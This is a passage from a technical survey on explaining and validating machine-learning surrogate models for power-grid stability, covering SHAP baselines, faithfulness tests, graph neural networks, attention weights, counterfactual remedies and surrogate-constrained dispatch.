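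The same research group, now at the University of Manchester, has since moved from the test grid to a reduced model of the British system. CIGRE's *Special Report for SC C4* (2026), prepared for an international conference of grid engineers, summarises the work. The group trained a neural network on 5,040 simulations to predict the lowest nadir anywhere on the system after the loss of the largest generating unit. The network's typical error was between 0.003 and 0.007 Hz, and the group used SHAP to identify the operating quantities that most influenced each prediction. The group proposes using the neural network to screen large numbers of scenarios in near real time and to estimate how much inertia the system needs.

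An error of a few thousandths of a hertz is very small compared with the 0.4 Hz between the two British thresholds of 49.2 and 48.8 Hz. However, it measures only the accuracy of the prediction, and a model can be accurate even if the contributions assigned to its inputs don't match their effects on the grid. SHAP values also can't reveal a missed alarm. If the model predicted 49.3 Hz and the simulation gave 49.0 Hz, the values would still add up exactly to 49.3 Hz.

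### A different baseline gives different credit

In the baseline for the nine-bus example, generators 2 and 3 average about 250 MW each, but demand is only 315 MW. Generator 1 would have to absorb about 185 MW to balance the system. The published SHAP values therefore explain how the present state differs from one that no operator would see.

A more natural comparison is a state in which the three generators share the demand equally, at 105 MW each. The formula for φᵢ gives the new credits:

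| | Published baseline (MW) | Equal shares (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline flow | −102.3 | +37.8 |
| Generator 2 | +82.6 | +32.5 |
| Generator 3 | −10.2 | −100.2 |
| **Prediction** | **−29.9** | **−29.9** |

The model, the grid state and the prediction are the same in both columns, but generator 3 is a minor influence in the first and the main influence in the second. Both columns are correct because they explain the prediction relative to different baselines. In the kind of question Miller describes, the baseline is the alternative that follows "instead of".

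Most software uses the average of the training data as the baseline, which may mix summer nights with winter evenings and include many states that engineers sampled only to find the edge of stability. An operator would usually learn more from a comparison with a real state. Suppose that an hour ago the largest unit was already producing 1.2 GW, but the other machines stored 200 GW·s. The nadir would then have been 49.4 Hz. With that state as the baseline, SHAP attributes the whole 0.4 Hz decline to stored energy and none of it to the unit, although it attributed most of the decline to the unit under the earlier baseline. A control-room display would therefore have to show the baseline next to the SHAP values, or operators could easily misread them.

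### Inputs that move together

Correlated inputs make SHAP values hard to interpret, as they did the coefficients in the Australian limit equations. Suppose each synchronous unit stores 4 GW·s, so the stored energy in GW·s is always four times the number of units running. One surrogate predicts the nadir from the stored energy, a second predicts it from the number of units, and a third averages the two predictions. All three predict the same nadir for every state in the training data.

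Now let the present state have 30 units and 120 GW·s, with a predicted nadir of 49.0 Hz against a baseline of 49.4. The credit depends on how the software fills in a missing input. It can treat the inputs as independent, or it can use the values that the missing input normally takes when the known one has its present value:

| Surrogate reads | Inputs treated as independent | Correlation preserved |
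|---|---|---|
| Stored energy only | Energy −0.40, units 0 | Energy −0.20, units −0.20 |
| Number of units only | Energy 0, units −0.40 | Energy −0.20, units −0.20 |
| Both | Energy −0.20, units −0.20 | Energy −0.20, units −0.20 |

If the software preserves the correlation between the number of units and their stored energy, it gives half the credit to the number of units even when the surrogate does not use that input. This attribution is unfaithful to the model. Treating the inputs as independent avoids the problem but requires predictions for impossible states, such as 30 units that store 200 GW·s. The model has no training data for such states, so its output may be arbitrary.

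Neither convention shows which quantity matters on the grid. To find out, engineers need states in which one changes without the other, such as after an operator connects a synchronous condenser, which adds stored energy but no generating unit. Such states are easy to simulate. Kilembe added random factors to the sampling so that wind output and the synchronous capacity it replaces would not always change together.

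Researchers who work with historical records have to find other evidence. In the data for Continental Europe, ramps in nuclear output tend to coincide with a rising frequency. Kruse and colleagues, who treated the inputs as independent, found the opposite effect in their models' SHAP values. They argue that nuclear output rises with demand, so the simple correlation reflects the effect of demand ramps. The SHAP result is more credible because it agrees with a fact from outside the model, that nuclear plants ramp slowly. Kruse and colleagues conclude that SHAP values give no scientific insight without knowledge of the field.

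### High credit and useful action

An input can receive much of the credit for a prediction even when changing it would not help. In the British data, the day-ahead electricity price was the most important input for the daily pattern of frequency control effort. Prices and control effort are both high during the day and low at night, but a lower price would not in itself steady the frequency. Holding back the British gas plants could even do harm, because they ramp largely in response to the frequency. At bus 34 on the 39-bus grid, the input with the most credit was the identity of the generator that trips, which operators cannot choose.

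An input can also offer a remedy even if it receives no credit for the prediction. In the comparison with an hour ago, the largest unit's output and the speed of the reserves receive no credit for the lower nadir because neither has changed. Yet reducing that output or speeding up the reserves would each bring the nadir back within its limit. An operator who looked for a remedy only among the inputs with high SHAP values would miss both. Finding a change that restores stability takes a separate calculation, which starts from the present state and searches over the quantities that the operator can control.

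## Testing an explanation against the model and the physics

An attribution method returns numbers for any model, even one it describes badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to make these numbers add up to the prediction, as SHAP values do, trivially pass a check of that sum. Engineers therefore need tests that a bad explanation could fail. Some tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour and others with known physics, and the results can conflict.

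### Deleting inputs

To test faithfulness, researchers most commonly delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction moves. They usually delete an input by replacing it with an average or baseline value. In the nadir example, SHAP attributed −0.60 Hz to the largest unit and −0.25 Hz to stored energy. Resetting the unit to its baseline output moves the prediction by 0.75 Hz, and resetting the stored energy moves it by 0.40 Hz, so SHAP ranked the two inputs in the right order.

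When a model has many inputs, researchers delete them one after another and plot how the prediction changes. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) does this with recorded electrical signals, blanking out the stretches ranked most relevant first. It also runs the test in reverse, starting from a blank signal and restoring the most relevant stretches first. If the ranking is faithful, the model's confidence falls early in the first test and recovers early in the second.

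The curve means little without a comparison. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a model of the Earth system, compares the explanation's ordering of the inputs with random orderings and with an ordering by input size. The ordering by size is harder to beat, because large inputs often receive large attributions anyway.

Deletion can create impossible states, as SHAP can when it treats inputs as independent. If an engineer resets one bus to its average voltage while its neighbours are collapsing, the prediction may jump because the resulting state is impossible, not because the bus matters. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two remedies. ROAR retrains the model without the deleted inputs, and ROAD replaces them with estimated values.

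Deleting an input and retraining the surrogate can understate that input's importance when inputs are correlated. Suppose a surrogate uses stored energy but not the number of generating units, which always rises and falls with it. If an engineer deletes stored energy and retrains, the new surrogate can use the number of units and predict just as well. Stored energy would then appear unimportant, although the original surrogate depended on it.

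Researchers can also test the faithfulness scores used to evaluate explanations. *F-Fidelity* (2024) starts with an explanation method and degrades it step by step with random changes. A sound score should rank the resulting versions in order of degradation.

### Dummy inputs, rival methods and known answers

A simpler check is to add a dummy input that cannot matter, such as a real measurement shuffled at random among the cases. An explanation that gives the dummy much credit is suspect, unless the model has fitted the noise. But this check cannot show whether the method divides credit correctly among the real inputs.

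Researchers also compare methods that work differently. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the present state x, and averages the model's slope along the way:

credit for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

For the nadir formula, it attributes −0.59 Hz to the unit and −0.26 Hz to stored energy, almost the same as SHAP. Such agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but it does not validate the baseline, because both methods use the same one.

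The most demanding test uses a problem whose physics is fully known. But the known answer describes the grid, and the model may predict the grid's behavior in another way. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns against using the known answer to score an explanation in that case, because a faithful explanation should differ from it.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network reads a grid as buses joined by lines instead of as one long list of measurements. Each bus starts with a list of numbers h, such as its power and voltage. Each layer of the network then updates the list using those of the neighbouring buses. In their review of graph methods, Sadric and colleagues give a simple version of the update:

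new h = σ(W × average of the neighbours' h + B × own h)

Training adjusts the matrices W and B, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After three layers, the prediction for a bus can depend on buses up to three lines away. Every bus uses the same W and B, so the trained network can run on a grid with a different layout. Adding layers lets a prediction draw on more distant buses, but it also makes the buses' lists increasingly alike, which limits how many layers are useful.

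### Fault ride-through on 1,000 synthetic grids

*Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment* (Sadric, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these checks to a stability model. Its data come from the project that Nauck, Büttner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Predicting Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids using Machine Learning*. The data cover 1,000 synthetic grids with 70 to 80 buses each and only renewable generation. Some buses have grid-forming inverters, which help support voltage and frequency. Most of the others count as loads, which include grid-following inverters because the simulation models them in the same way.

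For each bus, the simulation starts from 1,000 disturbed states that a fault might cause. The fault-ride-through probability is the share of these states from which the whole grid stays within its voltage and frequency limits. Producing the data took about 50,000 hours of processor time.

Sadric and colleagues trained several models on 700 of the grids and tested them on 150 others. The models received nine inputs per bus:

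- active and reactive power
- the time constant of the inverter's control (zero for loads)
- three totals for the properties of the connected lines
- three labels that mark the bus as an inverter, a load or the reference bus

The best graph network also received five properties of each line, including its power flows. It had a skill score of 0.903, where 0 is no better than linear regression and 1 is perfect. Models that processed each bus in isolation scored below 0.03.

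### Checking the explanations on a load flow

Before explaining the stability model, Sadric and colleagues tried the methods on a problem with a known equation. They generated 1,000 load-flow cases for a 39-bus grid and trained a network to predict the active power at each bus. In the equation, this power depends only on voltages V and angles θ at the bus and its direct neighbours:

Pᵢ = Σ VᵢVⱼ·[Gᵢⱼ·cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

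G and B describe the lines. The inputs were voltage, angle, reactive power and a dummy, which was reactive power shuffled among the cases.

At bus 16, Integrated Gradients ranked the angle first and assigned no attribution to the dummy input or to buses beyond the direct neighbours, all of which matches the equation. When the attributions were averaged over all buses, however, reactive power ranked first, although it does not appear in the equation. Sadric and colleagues conclude that the network uses the correlation between reactive and active power (0.72).

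That is plausible, but the test does not prove it, because a method that wrongly shifted credit from the angle to reactive power would produce the same ranking. Deleting reactive power and then the angle, and comparing the effects, would help distinguish the two possibilities. Sadric and colleagues leave such scores to future work because existing frameworks are hard to adapt to numerical predictions for individual buses.

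### What the stability model relied on

On the stability data, five gradient-based methods and a sampled version of the Shapley value all ranked the same three inputs highest: the load label, the inverter label and the inverter's time constant. In most of these methods, being a load raised the predicted stability and being an inverter lowered it. The power at the bus and the totals for its lines received almost no credit.

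Guided backpropagation reversed the signs of both labels, which Sadric and colleagues attribute to a known flaw in the method. They excluded GNNExplainer, another popular method, from the main analysis because it agreed with the other methods only under one choice of settings. This was sensible because agreement reached by adjusting the settings is not independent evidence.

The attributions also depend on the baseline, which was zero for every input after standardisation. For the labels, zero is the training-data average, so the baseline bus is roughly half load and half inverter. An operator comparing two real inverters would need a different baseline, and the inverter label's attribution would then be zero.

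### How type explains 90% of the variation

Sadric and colleagues also retrained the graph network on different sets of inputs. They report that it explained 90% of the variation (R² = 0.90) when given bus type and about 2% when given only continuous quantities. The first figure seems to conflict with the skill scores. If type alone explained that much, the models that processed each bus in isolation should have scored close to the graph network, because they also had the type labels.

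The conflict disappears once both figures are on the same scale. The skill score is

skill = (R² of model − R² of linear regression) / (1 − R² of linear regression)

Linear regression on each bus's own inputs reaches an R² of about 0.62, as Nauck and colleagues found. The best graph network averages 0.965, which gives a skill of about 0.91, close to the published 0.903. Applying the formula to the best run for each set of inputs gives:

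| Model and inputs | R² | Approximate skill |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, each bus's own inputs | 0.62 | 0 |
| Graph network, all inputs | 0.967 | 0.91 |
| Graph network, no line properties | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Graph network, no inverter time constant | 0.898 | 0.73 |
| Graph network, type labels and line properties | 0.901 | 0.74 |
| Graph network, three continuous bus quantities and line properties | 0.023 | −1.6 |

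The network that produced the 0.90 received each bus's type, the layout of the grid and the properties of every line, so its inputs identified which buses were inverters and what surrounded them. A bus's own inputs explain roughly 62% of the variation, and most of the remaining gain comes from its surroundings.

The continuous bus quantities don't measurably improve the predictions, since a network with every input except the time constant does no better than one with only type labels and line properties. But the line properties include power flows, and removing them more than doubles the unexplained variation, from 3.3% to 7.5%. The published attributions cover only the bus inputs, so the stability model may use power flows in ways they can't show.

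Each row of the table also describes a newly trained network, so the results show what a network can learn from each set of inputs. The attributions describe how the original network used its inputs. Both support the same conclusion about bus type, which is therefore better supported than it would be by either alone.

### Is it a fault to rely on type?

The network relied on bus type, although an engineer might have expected it to learn mainly from power flows. Sadric and colleagues consider this reliance physically reasonable, because inverters and loads obey different dynamic equations. They point out that the network also learned a relationship built into the simulation, in which a longer time constant makes an inverter bus more stable. A boosted-tree model with no access to the grid's layout also relied on bus type.

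The network explains 92.5% of the variation among inverters and 90.0% among loads, so it does more than distinguish inverters from loads. Nauck and colleagues found that buses with identical inverter settings can survive every disturbance or none, so a bus's surroundings must affect its stability. The attributions reflect this in the extreme cases, where the direct neighbours receive more credit than the bus itself. On average, 84% of the neighbours of the least stable loads are inverters, compared with 50% for all loads.

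However, the simulation disturbed the two types differently. Every disturbance changed the voltage and angle at a bus, but for grid-forming inverters it also shifted the frequency by up to 1 Hz in either direction. The type label therefore also identifies the buses that received the additional disturbance, and that disturbance may account for part of the inverters' lower stability. The boosted trees were trained on the same simulations, so they cannot separate the effect of type from the effect of the frequency shift. Repeating some simulations without the shift would show how much of the difference remains.

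Even if the difference is entirely physical, it has limited use in a control room. A bus's type does not change from day to day, so it cannot explain why the bus is vulnerable tonight but was not yesterday.

A faithful explanation can thus describe a model that did not learn what engineers expected, and engineers still have to decide whether what it learned is good enough for the grid. They also need to repeat the accuracy tests when the model moves to a new grid. On a 72-bus test grid absent from training, the same inputs still ranked highest in the stability model's explanations. But when Nauck and colleagues tested a different graph network on a version of that grid, its R² fell from 0.90 to 0.60, below the 0.72 of linear regression.

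### Removing a line from the weakest bus

Sadric and colleagues then used the network to look for improvements. In each of the 150 test grids, they found the bus with the lowest predicted stability, removed each line in turn and ran the network again. They accepted a removal only if it met three conditions:

1. The grid stayed connected.
2. The lowest predicted stability on the grid did not fall.
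3. No bus lost more than 0.05 in predicted stability.

Among the accepted removals, they chose the one that helped the weakest bus most.

The predicted stability of that bus rose by about 45% on average. Removing a line can improve actual stability because it changes how power and disturbances spread, an effect called Braess's paradox. More than 80% of the predicted change occurred at the ends of the removed line and their direct neighbours.

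No simulation has confirmed the gain, and the search method is likely to exaggerate it. In an invented example, ten removals have no real effect on a bus with a predicted stability of 0.20, and the errors in the predicted changes have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will still appear to raise the bus's stability by about 0.08 on average, or 38%, because the search selects the most favourable error. The three conditions also don't rule out overloads on the remaining lines or require that the grid could survive the loss of another line.

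Sadric and colleagues present the search as a way to shortlist options for simulation, since simulating each grid takes hours and running the network takes seconds. The shortlist's usefulness depends mainly on what share of its removals also work in simulation, which they propose measuring next.

### Cascading failures in PowerGraph

*PowerGraph* is a public benchmark that scores explanations against both the model and the simulated grid. Varbella, Amara and colleagues (2024) simulated cascading failures, in which an initial outage makes further lines trip, on three standard test grids and a 29-bus model of the British system. They trained graph networks to recognise the cases in which a cascade cuts off customers, and treated the lines that tripped during the cascade as the correct explanation. They then used each explanation method to identify the lines that mattered most to the prediction.

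Most methods did well on one score and badly on the other. On the three test grids, the gradient-based methods Saliency and Integrated Gradients were the most faithful to the model, yet their explanations contained none of the lines that tripped. Only GSAT did well on both scores. Its balanced accuracy in finding the tripped lines was about 0.9 on the 24-bus grid and almost 0.8 on the British grid.

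The known answer, the set of lines that tripped, scored badly for faithfulness on the 39-bus and 118-bus grids, so the model did not need those lines to predict a cascade. The tripped lines show how the failure spread, but the model's input describes the grid before that happens, and its prediction may rely on heavy loading elsewhere. An engineer deciding which lines to reinforce needs to know how the failure spreads, while a developer checking the model needs to know what its prediction relies on.

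The results for the larger grids are weak evidence. The 118-bus grid supplied only 11 cases to explain, compared with 3,416 for the 24-bus grid. Those 11 cases had an average of 3.4 tripped lines out of 186, and every method's faithfulness on them was close to zero.

### Attention weights as explanations

The attention weights in some networks look like a ready-made explanation. *Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning-Enabled Short-Term Voltage Stability Assessment* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a model that predicts voltage collapse on part of a provincial grid in South China. The model uses half a second of post-fault voltage and power measurements from 69 buses. On 1,539 cases with line outages absent from training, it produced 22 missed alarms and 14 false alarms, an accuracy of 97.7%.

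The model learns a weight for each pair of buses. Deng and colleagues show the weights for two faults. In the first, voltages sagged throughout one region, and the weights highlighted the whole region. In the second, two buses at the ends of a disconnected line received higher weights. Deng and colleagues suggest that the weights can indicate where the voltage is sagging and may help choose sites for emergency control.

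Two cases are too few to establish this, and the model's training could also explain the pattern. Part of that training penalises large weights between buses whose measurements differ. Buses whose voltages sag together have similar measurements, so they tend to receive large weights whether or not the model's prediction depends on them.

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace proposed that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the prediction. In their experiments on text models, randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, although simpler models came closer to meeting these criteria.

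Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these experiments did not prove the claim in the title. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts their objection that Jain and Wallace had constructed misleading weights separately for each case. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a rival model to produce misleading weights for a whole dataset, those weights carried less useful information than the originals. They concluded that attention weights may explain something about a model but are not its one true explanation. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) describes the question as still contested.

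Grid researchers can use attention weights cautiously by checking them against other evidence. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026), which predicts power flows, compares each line's attention weight with the line's electrical properties and uses Integrated Gradients to analyse the bus inputs. It states that attention weights alone do not establish causal influence. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) offers a deletion test suited to graph networks. The test reduces the attention on a connection but leaves the connection in place, which avoids creating a grid unfamiliar to the model.

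Tests like these would show whether the South China model's predictions depend on its weights. If shuffling the weights left the predictions unchanged, the map of weights would show the voltage sag but not explain the prediction. Even if the predictions changed, engineers would still have to simulate the emergency action at the suggested site.

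## Explanations that name a remedy

When a surrogate predicts that the grid would become unstable after the next trip, an operator wants to know how far the grid is past the limit and what would bring it back. On one view, an operator who knows both understands the warning, even without knowing how the model computed it. Engineers used this standard long before machine learning. It is a stricter requirement for a surrogate than attribution, because someone may act on the answer.

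### Margins and sensitivities

A stability margin is the distance between the present state and the limit. In the nadir example it is 49.0 − 49.2, or −0.2 Hz. For voltage stability, engineers usually quote the load margin in megawatts.

A sensitivity is the change in the margin per unit of change in one quantity, with the others held fixed. Turning the largest unit down raises the nadir by 1.67 Hz per gigawatt, so closing the 0.2 Hz gap should take a reduction of about 120 MW. The nadir formula gives 127 MW, because each further megawatt raises the nadir slightly less. For stored energy, the same method gives an addition of 24 GW·s, but the grid needs 30. Unlike SHAP values, sensitivities need no baseline, but they are accurate only for small changes.

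Greene, Dobson and Alvarado (2002), in *Sensitivity of Transfer Capability Margins With a Fast Formula*, showed how to estimate the effect of any parameter on the largest safe transfer without repeating the whole calculation. For voltage collapse, the derivation is short. Write the network equations as F(x, λ, p) = 0, where x holds the voltages and angles, λ is the load level and p is something the operator can change. If p changes a little, the nose of the power-voltage curve moves so that

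J·dx + Fλ·dλ + Fp·dp = 0

Here J, Fλ and Fp are the derivatives of F with respect to x, λ and p. At the nose, J is singular, so some row vector w satisfies w·J = 0. Multiplying by w removes the unknown dx and leaves

dλ/dp = −(w·Fp) / (w·Fλ)

One calculation of the nose therefore gives the sensitivity of the maximum load to every parameter p. For a single line feeding a load that draws no reactive power, the sensitivity to reactive power supplied at the load end is 1 MW per MVAr. If the maximum load is 1,000 MW, the estimated gain from adding 100 MVAr is 100 MW, and the exact gain is 95 MW.

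Greene and Dobson (1998), in *Voltage Collapse Margin Sensitivity Methods*, applied such sensitivities to the grid of south-west England. More recently, *Voltage Stability Assessment with Path-Coupled Load Growth and Corrective Generator Response* (2026) used them to choose a redispatch that raises the margin while keeping every generator within its capability and preserving the active power balance. Those two constraints matter because each sensitivity is calculated as if the operator could change that quantity alone.

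### The counterfactual as an optimisation

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest feasible change of inputs that would change the model's verdict. For a grid, the search for one is an optimisation:

minimise the cost of moving from u₀ to u, subject to

- m(u, d) ≥ 0
- generation = demand + losses
- u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max, and line flows within their limits

The settings that the operator can change are u, and their present values are u₀. Everything else, such as the weather and the contingency, is in d, and m is the margin that the surrogate predicts. General-purpose machine-learning methods typically search only for a nearby input with a different classification, so engineers have to add the power balance and the equipment limits as constraints.

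A counterfactual explanation names a remedy only if it changes something the operator can control. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) explains dispatch decisions by varying only demand. In its five-bus example, a user asks why the cheapest generator produces 234 MW rather than at least 400 MW. The answer is that demand at one bus would have had to be 190 MW instead of 140 MW. That may satisfy a regulator, but an operator cannot order customers to use more power. The extra demand also relieves a different line from the one with the highest shadow price (the saving from one more megawatt of line capacity), so a user who looked only at shadow prices would probably have studied the wrong line.

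### Two generators

Suppose unit A is the 1,200 MW unit from the nadir example, and unit B produces 600 MW out of a possible 850. Unit B also supplies 0.02 GW per second of the 0.15 GW per second of reserve, and must keep 150 MW of capacity spare to do so. Moving 1 MW of output from A to B costs £30 an hour, and paying a factory to use 1 MW less costs £200. All other generators stay as they are.

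The nearest change on paper is to turn A down by 127 MW and leave everything else alone. This is impossible, because generation would then fall short of demand and the frequency would drop without any fault. Adding the constraints one at a time changes the answer:

| Constraints | Unit A | Unit B | Demand | Nadir after A trips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted nadir only | −127 MW | 0 | 0 | No steady state | |
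| Power balance added | −127 MW | +127 MW | 0 | 49.08 Hz | £3,810 |
| B keeps its reserve | −127 MW | +100 MW | −27 MW | 49.2 Hz | £8,400 |
| B gives up its reserve | −201 MW | +201 MW | 0 | 49.2 Hz | £6,030 |

The remedy in the second row fails even though it keeps B below 850 MW. It leaves B with only 123 MW of spare capacity, so B can no longer supply its reserve, and the nadir is still too low. Of the two remedies that work, the cheaper one moves far more power than the first answer indicated. An operator who sees only "move 201 MW from A to B" may wonder why the number is so large, so a good display would also show the lost reserve.

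A surrogate that receives the outputs but has never learned that reserve depends on spare capacity would accept the second row. Time can also be a constraint. If B can raise its output by only 10 MW a minute, the remedy takes 20 minutes. *A control system framework for counterfactuals* (2025), which is aimed at medical uses, defines the counterfactual as the least control effort that steers a system from one set of states into another, so the counterfactual includes the route as well as the end state.

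### Counterfactuals for infeasible dispatch and cascades

The counterfactual methods proposed for grids in 2025 and 2026 mostly address problems related to voltage and frequency stability rather than stability itself. In *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization*, Mohammadian, Van Boven and Baker (2025) trained a neural network and a decision tree to recognise loads that no dispatch could serve within the line and generator limits. They then searched for load changes that would reverse the classification and checked each one with a conventional solver. The changes restored feasibility in every infeasible test case on grids with 30 and 300 buses.

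The adjustments were larger than necessary, however. On the 30-bus grid the average adjustment was about 11 MW, compared with 5.3 MW for the true optimum. On the 300-bus grid it was 89 MW for the network and 93 MW for the tree, compared with 54 MW. Computing the true optimum on the larger grid took about a quarter of a second, so the surrogate saves little time on this problem. Its main advantage is that it offers a choice of remedies. Because the method favors options that differ from one another, some can cut much more load than others. In one published example, the network's three options cut 4, 30 and 7 MW.

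In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) trained a graph network on the consequences of actions. They replayed each of 2,860 simulated post-outage states under several permitted actions, such as redispatch or reconnecting a line, for 22,880 runs in all. Demand and weather were the same in every replay of a state, so the action caused any difference in outcome.

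In simulated operation, their controller predicted five steps ahead for each candidate action, carried out the best one, observed the result and planned again. The grid failed in 12.2% of runs, compared with 53.3% when nobody intervened and 11.1% when the simulator itself was used to compare the actions. The failures were cascades of overloaded lines, and the method has not yet been shown to choose actions that counter a deep frequency nadir or voltage collapse.

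### Learned rules as dispatch constraints

Stability researchers often solve much the same optimisation problem without calling the answer a counterfactual. They put the surrogate model into the program that sets generator outputs, so the program returns a dispatch that the surrogate predicts is secure. This is preventive control, since the operator acts before any fault.

A decision tree needs some translation, because a state has to satisfy the tests of one stable leaf and can ignore the others. Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation*, give each stable leaf a variable z that is either 0 or 1. For the leaf "reserve of at least 200 MVAr", the constraint is

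reserve ≥ 200 − M·(1 − z)

where M is a large number. If z = 1, the test applies. If z = 0, the right-hand side is so low that the test has no effect. The program must set exactly one z to 1, so it chooses the leaf as well as the dispatch. Their tree for a 39-bus grid had 82 acceptable leaves, and solving this single problem took 26% less time than solving one problem per leaf.

Neural networks can serve as constraints too. *Neural Networks for Encoding Dynamic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2020) used one this way for a 14-bus grid, and the network was 99% accurate in tests. That accuracy is surprisingly weak evidence about the resulting dispatches.

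### How an optimiser finds the errors

The main objection to these methods is that an optimiser drives the grid to the states where the surrogate is most wrong. Security usually costs money, so a state that the surrogate wrongly accepts as secure tends to be cheaper than one it rightly accepts. Minimising cost over the accepted states therefore favours the insecure ones.

Cremer and colleagues trained their tree on 500,000 states, labelling a state secure if no single line outage would cut off customers. Its test error was at most 0.02%, but when they used the same tree to constrain the dispatch for new loads, at least 70% of the resulting states were insecure. The rates differ because test states are scattered throughout the region, while the cheapest solution of a linear problem lies at a corner or along an edge. If a leaf contains 26 states and the only two misclassified ones are at its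 cheapest corner, the leaf's test error is 7.7%, but every dispatch that ends up at that corner is insecure.

Hou and colleagues found a similar gap. Their sparse trees were only slightly more accurate than their dense trees in tests, but left far fewer dispatches insecure on the 118-bus grid (6.5%, compared with 26%).

A counterfactual can have the same problem, because the search stops as soon as the surrogate's result changes, so the remedy only just meets the limit. If the surrogate overestimates the nadir there by 0.02 Hz, the actual nadir will be 0.02 Hz below the limit. The search for lines to remove from synthetic grids carried the same risk.

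### Safety margins

The simplest remedy is to add a safety margin to the tree's rules. Cremer and colleagues moved every threshold in the tree towards the secure side and chose the size of the margin by generating and checking trial dispatches. With a margin of 48 MW, all 100 trial dispatches were secure and cost roughly 1% more than the cheapest truly secure dispatch. The method works because it measures errors on the states that the optimiser produces. But 100 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and the extra cost was small partly because the generators had similar prices.

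A single margin for the whole grid is also crude. At a shift of about 23 MW, one low-cost leaf disappeared from the Cremer tree and the cost jumped. *Stability-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) instead uses a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and enforces rotor-angle stability as a probabilistic constraint. This constraint can require a larger margin where training cases are scarce.

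### Retraining near the boundary

Another response is to improve the surrogate where the optimiser will use it. Garcia, LoGiudice and colleagues did this for frequency stability in *Transient Stability-Constrained OPF* (2025), using a 37-bus test grid of Hawaii. (Their title uses "transient" in a broad sense.) Frequency on the 60 Hz system had to stay above 58.5 Hz after the loss of the largest generator. They limited each turbine to its rated output, so, like unit B, a generator near full load had little reserve.

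Their neural network gives each dispatch a score between 0 (unstable) and 1 (stable). After a first round of ordinary dispatches, the training program repeatedly searched for feasible dispatches that scored close to 0.5, simulated them and retrained the network on the results. Thirty rounds of 500 simulations produced 15,000 cases. For comparison, they trained another network on 100,000 ordinary least-cost dispatches. When used as a constraint, that network did not improve stability, and at strict thresholds it made stability worse.

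They tested the retrained network by simulating the final dispatches for 960 new load patterns. Without a stability constraint, 12.8% of the dispatches were unstable. Requiring a score of 0.92 reduced this to 0.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Requiring 0.98 removed every unstable case and raised the cost by 37%. At the strict settings, the program turned the largest generator down from 87 MW to its minimum of 20 MW.

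The search looks for states where the network's output is uncertain, so it could miss an unstable region that the network wrongly scores at 0.99 for stability. Only tests on the final dispatches would reveal such a region. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025) depends less on the model when it looks for the stability boundary. It switches generators on until an unstable case becomes stable, or off until a stable one becomes unstable.

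The shape of the surrogate matters as well. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization*, used networks whose output is a convex function of the dispatch. If low output means "stable", the accepted region has no holes or separate islands, and a solver can find the true optimum under the surrogate. They scheduled generators for ten days on two test grids and rechecked each hour with a standard formula for small-signal stability, the ability to withstand small disturbances:

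| Grid and method | Unstable hours | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, no stability constraint | 22.9% | |
| 14 buses, low output means stable | 0% | 3% |
| 118 buses, no stability constraint | 26.7% | |
| 118 buses, low output means stable | 0% | 17% |
| 118 buses, high output means stable | 2.5% | 42% |

The last row uses the same kind of network with the inequality reversed. That version was only about 90% accurate because its shape did not fit the real boundary. Its schedule also cost more and was less secure.

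Accuracy can also conflict with acceptable market pricing. The best network of Garcia and colleagues took each generator's output as a separate input, which would have led to different prices for two generators at the same bus. Restricting the inputs to each bus's net power and the total reserve gave uniform prices at each bus, but left at least 2.6% of dispatches unstable.

### Simulating the proposed action

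The most direct response is to simulate the remedy before anyone carries it out. A surrogate may have to screen thousands of states, but a remedy produces only one to simulate. At one minute per contingency, checking that state against a list of 1,980 contingencies takes 33 hours on one processor core, or about 20 minutes on a hundred. The operator needs to check the full list because moving 201 MW from A to B fixes the frequency problem but may overload a line or weaken the voltage near A.

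If the remedy fails in simulation, engineers can add the case to the training data and search again, though an operator with ten minutes to act may have to use a more cautious remedy. If it succeeds, the simulation shows that the remedy works in the simulated grid, but not that it was necessary. When the original warning was a false alarm, the proposed redispatch will usually pass every check, and the operator will pay for it without learning that the grid was already secure. Simulating the present state as well as the proposed one would reveal the false alarm.

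## Guarantees and simulation checks in place of explanation

An operator who simulates a remedy before using it does not need to know how the surrogate model found it. Some engineers take the same view of the model's ordinary stability predictions. If they can prove a limit on the model's error, or catch its errors before anyone acts on them, they see little need to understand how it reached its predictions.

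Test accuracy is not enough for this, because no test can cover every state. Stiasny and colleagues note that ten inputs with ten values each make ten billion combinations. Supporters of this view therefore rely on proofs that cover every state in a region, or on procedures that pass doubtful cases to a simulator.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification proves that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a region. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which takes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs and outputs z = max(ẑ, 0). To make this function manageable for a solver, engineers give each unit a binary variable r, which is either 0 or 1, and write

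- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ
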